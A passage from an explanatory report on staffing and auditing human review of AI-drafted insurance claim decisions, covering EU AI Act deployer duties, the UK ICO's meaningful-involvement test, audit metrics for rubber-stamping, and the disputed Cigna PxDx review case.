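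A deployer's lawyer could answer that EU legislators regulate working time explicitly when they want to, as when they limited airport screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray images at a time. Support might mean a manual, a help desk or a colleague to call. Article 26(3) also preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities", and staff hours are plainly a resource. A company facing a fine could reasonably complain that it could not have known how many hours the law required.

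The first reading seems right for extreme cases. Article 26(3) protects the deployer's freedom to organise resources to implement the oversight measures. A deployer can therefore choose between hiring reviewers, removing their other duties and using the system less, but it can't choose an arrangement in which nobody can carry out the measures. The second reading is right that the Act contains no staffing ratio, so a regulator would struggle to show that 5 minutes a file is unlawful if 6 is lawful.

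No court can settle this soon, because nobody can breach the duty before it applies. The Commission may settle it earlier. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidance on deployers' obligations among the documents the Commission planned for 2026. In the meantime, a deployer that has recorded how it calculated its review hours is in a much better position than one that never considered how many it needed.

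### The British test of meaningful involvement

When an organisation makes a significant decision about someone by computer alone, British data protection law entitles them to find out about the decision, comment on it, ask for human intervention, and contest it. *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, treats a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Having a person in the process therefore exempts an organisation from these safeguards only if that person's involvement is meaningful.

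The regulator's test has four parts. A person must actively review the decision before it takes effect, a requirement that Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) highlights. The reviewer must have the power to change the decision and the training to know when to change it. The reviewer must also check every decision, because checking only some leaves the others without human involvement.

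Cardiff's review of every draft before payment would pass this test if the reviewers really do it. Reviewing a 10% sample would not pass, nor would reading every file a week after payment. In either case, if the decisions are significant enough, the insurer would have to treat those that nobody reviewed beforehand as automated and offer claimants the safeguards.

The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter. The ICO (2026) consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May, after a new law had relaxed the rules on automated decisions. *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026) dates that change to 5 February. The law previously prohibited most significant decisions made by computer alone, and now generally allows them with safeguards. The ICO must produce a statutory code of practice on AI, which courts must take into account. The draft guidance does not have that status,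 but it is the best available indication of how the regulator will judge a claim that a person was involved in a decision.

The ICO spoke with over 30 employers about recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes its finding that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions", even though they described their tools as supporting a recruiter's decision. Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* adds that the human review employers claimed was often inconsistent, superficial or unevenly applied.

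The employers volunteered, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026), so they are not a representative sample, and "many" does not specify a rate. The problem may well be more common among employers that did not volunteer, because an employer that knew its checks were weak would have had little reason to do so.

Organisations describe their own checking much more favourably in surveys. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's impact, cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67% said they checked significantly, and 2% reported no oversight. These self-reported figures cover AI in general, not only decisions about people. The assessment also estimates that 1% of British businesses used automated decision-making in 2024, and explains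 that many organisations class their systems as decision support instead. If the finding about employers holds elsewhere, the 1% estimate is too low.

The assessment does estimate the cost of reading the guidance. A manager reading its 14,184 words at 75 words a minute needs 3 hours and 10 minutes, which costs £111. But it gives no time or cost for carrying out the reviews, so a manager can't use it to find out what meaningful involvement costs. This is defensible, because the assessment counts costs that the guidance causes and attributes most compliance costs to the legislation, and because an organisation can choose full automation with safeguards instead. At £30 an hour, Cardiff's 120 hours of review a week cost £3,600, more than 30 times the cost of reading the guidance once.

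### Comparing hours needed, budgeted and worked

An auditor can begin with the hours needed, budgeted and worked over the same weeks. The hours needed come from the office's staffing calculation. The hours budgeted are those on the rota, minus any that clash with other duties. The hours worked come from software logs, which the auditor should correct by watching a few sessions. Cardiff needs 156 hours a week and budgets 160.

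If the budgeted review hours are far below the need, the auditor can report the arrangement as inadequate without checking the logs. If the budget is adequate but handlers work only half of those hours, somebody is probably cancelling review time or filling it with phone calls, and the phone rota should show when. If handlers work all the hours they need but errors still get through, more time may not help, and the auditor should look at their training, the evidence in the files and the standard they are checking against.

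The audit should include a busy week. Cardiff's budget looks adequate in a quiet fortnight in June, but reviewers are most likely to start skimming in the weeks after a storm. To keep some independence, the auditor should not report to the manager who sets the reviewers' workload.

These checks depend on records that the office may not have. The six-month minimum retention period in Article 26 applies to logs that the AI system generates automatically. Those logs might record when a handler clicked "approve" but not when she opened the file, so nobody could calculate how long she took. An office should check that its claims software records both times and keeps them long enough for a yearly audit to cover the full year.

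### Reading the records

An auditor cannot tell from hours alone what reviewers did with their time, so the auditor also needs other measures. A suspicious result on any of these measures may have an innocent explanation, and people can game all of them.

| Measure | Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review times | Many approvals within seconds | The claims are simple, or handlers read the files in another program | Leaving a draft open until enough time has passed |
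| Backlog | A growing queue, or an empty one despite too few hours | A short surge, or a fast and skilled team | Approving drafts unread, or moving them to another queue |
| Overrule rate | Reviewers change almost nothing | The system is rarely wrong | Making trivial changes to correct drafts |
| Inserted errors caught | Far fewer than in earlier tests | The new tests are harder | Learning to spot the tests, or warning colleagues |
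| Stops | Nobody has ordered one, or the system kept running | Nothing serious has gone wrong | Holding a drill when everyone expects it |

Average review times are especially misleading. Nine approvals of 20 seconds and one file left open for 57 minutes over lunch average 6 minutes, Cardiff's standard. The auditor should look at the whole distribution of review times and check whether longer files take longer to review. If handlers spend no more time on a claim with 40 pages of documents than on a claim with three, they are probably not reading the documents. A cluster of approvals just above a minimum time suggests that handlers are waiting for a timer to run out.

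An empty queue is a bad sign in an office that has a quarter of the review hours it needs, because some drafts must be leaving the queue without adequate review.

The overrule rate is the easiest measure to misread because it doesn't show what share of the system's errors handlers catch. Suppose Cardiff's handlers change 24 of 1,200 drafts in a week, or 2%. If the system got 32 drafts wrong, handlers caught 75% of the errors and missed 8. If it got 96 wrong, they caught only 25% and missed 72, but the log would be the same.

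To tell a good system from rubber-stamping, the auditor can have experienced handlers decide a random sample of approved claims again from the original files. A sample of 200 approvals would contain one or two errors on average under the better system and about 12 under the worse one. The handlers should also recheck some of the drafts that reviewers changed, in case reviewers are turning correct decisions into wrong ones.

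Inserted errors measure detection more directly. The auditor should write some of these errors herself and not show them to the manager beforehand. If handlers catch a much larger share of the office's usual test errors than of hers, they have probably learned what the usual ones look like.

For stops, the auditor needs to know who ordered each one, when the system stopped, and who restarted it and why. An office with no stops may have had no cause for one, so she could ask a handler to pause the system for one type of claim, without warning anyone else. If the pause takes two days because it needs a ticket to the IT department, the handler's job description gives her an authority she mostly can't use in practice. The auditor should also talk to whoever ordered the last real stop. If that person got into trouble for it, the others will have noticed and may be reluctant to order stops themselves.

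### An audit of the Leeds office

Leeds added "check the output" to every claims handler's duties and changed nothing else. Suppose Leeds receives as many claims as Cardiff, its system has the same 8% error rate, and an auditor examines a normal week.

The log shows that handlers spent about 15 seconds on each of 960 of the 1,200 drafts, about a minute and a half on each of another 180, and about 8 minutes on each of the remaining 60. That is 16.5 hours of review in total, but checking every draft properly would take 120 hours. Handlers opened the photographs or the policy wording for only one claim in ten.

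| In one week | Leeds | Cardiff |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on the rota for review and rework | 0 | 160 |
| Hours spent on review | 16.5 | 120 |
| Drafts changed or rejected | 12 | 72 |
| Inserted errors caught, out of 100 | 12 | 75 |
| Wrong decisions that take effect | 84 | 24 |
| Hours of rework | 126 | 36 |

The Leeds manager defends the system by pointing out that a person approved every decision, no drafts are waiting, and handlers changed only 1% of the drafts. He takes this as proof that the system works well. He adds that his handlers are experienced and can see at a glance whether a draft is right.

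The auditor tests this by having 200 of the approved claims decided again. Fourteen (7%) are wrong, and allowing for chance, the true error rate is probably between 4% and 11%. The rate in Cardiff is about 2%. The system is therefore less accurate than the low overrule rate suggested, and the experienced handlers are not catching its mistakes at a glance. The test with inserted errors supports the same conclusion. The auditor also watches several handlers at work and finds that they aren't reading the files somewhere the log does not cover.

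The nominal check at Leeds saves little time. Each wrong decision causes 90 minutes of rework, so the 84 that get through create 126 hours of rework, mostly for the complaints team. Including review time, Leeds spends 142.5 hours a week on checking and rework, which is 13.5 hours less than Cardiff's 156, but it sends out 60 more wrong decisions.

Under the ICO's draft test, Leeds would also have trouble claiming meaningful human involvement. It has probably been making automated decisions without telling claimants or offering them the safeguards.

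### The Cigna reviews

Records of this kind rarely become public, but in March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a process called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. Software checks whether the diagnosis on a bill is one for which Cigna considers the billed test or treatment necessary. If it is, Cigna pays automatically; otherwise, a company doctor signs off on the refusal. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

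At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. Spending one minute on each would have taken 5,000 hours, the work of about 24 people with 25 hours a week each for the task. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months. Even if she had done nothing else for eight hours every working day, she would have had less than 10 seconds for each claim, so an auditor could have spotted the problem from the number of cases alone.

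The average may also make the reviews look more individual than they were. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". If so, a doctor could finish a batch without looking at any particular claim for even one second.

Cigna already collected much of the data an auditor would want. ProPublica described internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast the company's doctors worked, and doctors received a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said that reviewing each refusal manually would mean hiring many more medical directors, so on his account the small number of doctors was part of the design.

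The number of appeals would have been a poor check on the process. A Cigna document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal, so most wrong refusals would never have been appealed. ProPublica followed one patient, himself a doctor, whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover. Another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and the patient won only when an independent reviewer examined his records, seven months after the test.

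Cigna calls the story "riddled with factual errors". It describes PxDx as simple sorting technology that matches codes without algorithms or AI, covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it examines. Cigna says the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that a physician can resubmit a bill with an updated code. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna also calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its medical directors approve a refusal after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information.

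The 94% figure does not answer the criticism, because software pays those claims without a doctor and the dispute is about the rest. Cigna's better argument is that the task is simple. If a refusal depends only on whether a code is on a list, a doctor has little to check and may not need long. But then her signature adds hardly any protection, while a patient who receives a letter signed by a doctor will naturally assume that she considered his case. Whether PxDx counts as AI matters less here, since either way the same small number of doctors would have had only a few seconds for each case.

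By August 2026 no court had decided whether the reviews were adequate. A proposed class action in California accuses Cigna of refusing claims in batches without meaningful medical review. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that the judge allowed part of the case to proceed in March 2025. He dismissed the claim that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits but let some plaintiffs continue with claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition.

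Cigna has since handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In that August filing, the two sides proposed that the plaintiffs seek approval for a class action on 29 October 2026, with arguments continuing until March 2027. The existing trial date was 30 November 2027. The documents and testimony may eventually establish how long the doctors really spent, which neither ProPublica's spreadsheets nor Cigna's denial can settle alone.

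### What must follow a failed audit

An audit is of little use if the Leeds office can receive the report, promise to do better and carry on as before. Before the audit, the insurer should decide who can restrict or withdraw the system and how long a failing office has to fix the problem.

Without waiting for the fix, Leeds should hold any draft that would cause serious harm if it were wrong, such as a refusal after a house fire, until a handler has time to check it properly. It also has to deal with the wrong decisions already sent, which at 84 a week come to about 2,200 in six months. Rechecking every draft approved in that period would take about 3,100 hours, so the office might begin with refusals, which would take about 460 hours if they are 15% of the total.

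The office can then provide more review time. Like Cardiff, Leeds needs eight full-time reviewers, or almost ten hours a week from each of 20 handlers at work. This should be possible, since the AI system saves the office over 400 hours a week compared with deciding claims by hand. The insurer has given those hours to other work and would have to take some back.

The insurer could instead limit the AI system's output to what its handlers can check, but this works poorly for new claims. If Leeds could find only 78 hours a week, its handlers could check 480 claims at 80% utilisation, and deciding the other 720 by hand would take 360 hours. More realistically, the insurer could review only the complicated claims and tell the other claimants that a computer made the decision. British law now allows this more widely, but the insurer would have to provide the required safeguards and meet stricter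 conditions where a claim involves health information. More errors would also get through.

If the office can do neither by the deadline, it should withdraw the system, at least for the types of claim where errors do the most harm. It should do the same if handlers have enough time and still miss most of the inserted errors, because more hours will not fix the review. Suspending a high-risk system may also be a legal duty in the EU, where Article 26(5) requires it if the system seems dangerous even when the deployer follows the instructions. Leaving oversight unstaffed, contrary to the instructions, is a different problem, which the deployer can solve by providing the staff.

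Whatever Leeds chooses, the auditor should repeat the measurements after about four weeks, with new inserted errors and a new random sample. A revised rota is not enough, because the handlers may not get the hours it lists, just as they did not get the time they were supposed to find before.

Withdrawing the system also takes staff. Deciding 1,200 claims a week by hand takes 600 hours, and an insurer that has already cut those jobs cannot switch the system off without delaying customers' claims. It should therefore work out who would handle the claims if the system failed an audit before it reduces the team. Otherwise, it won't act on an auditor's recommendation to withdraw the system.
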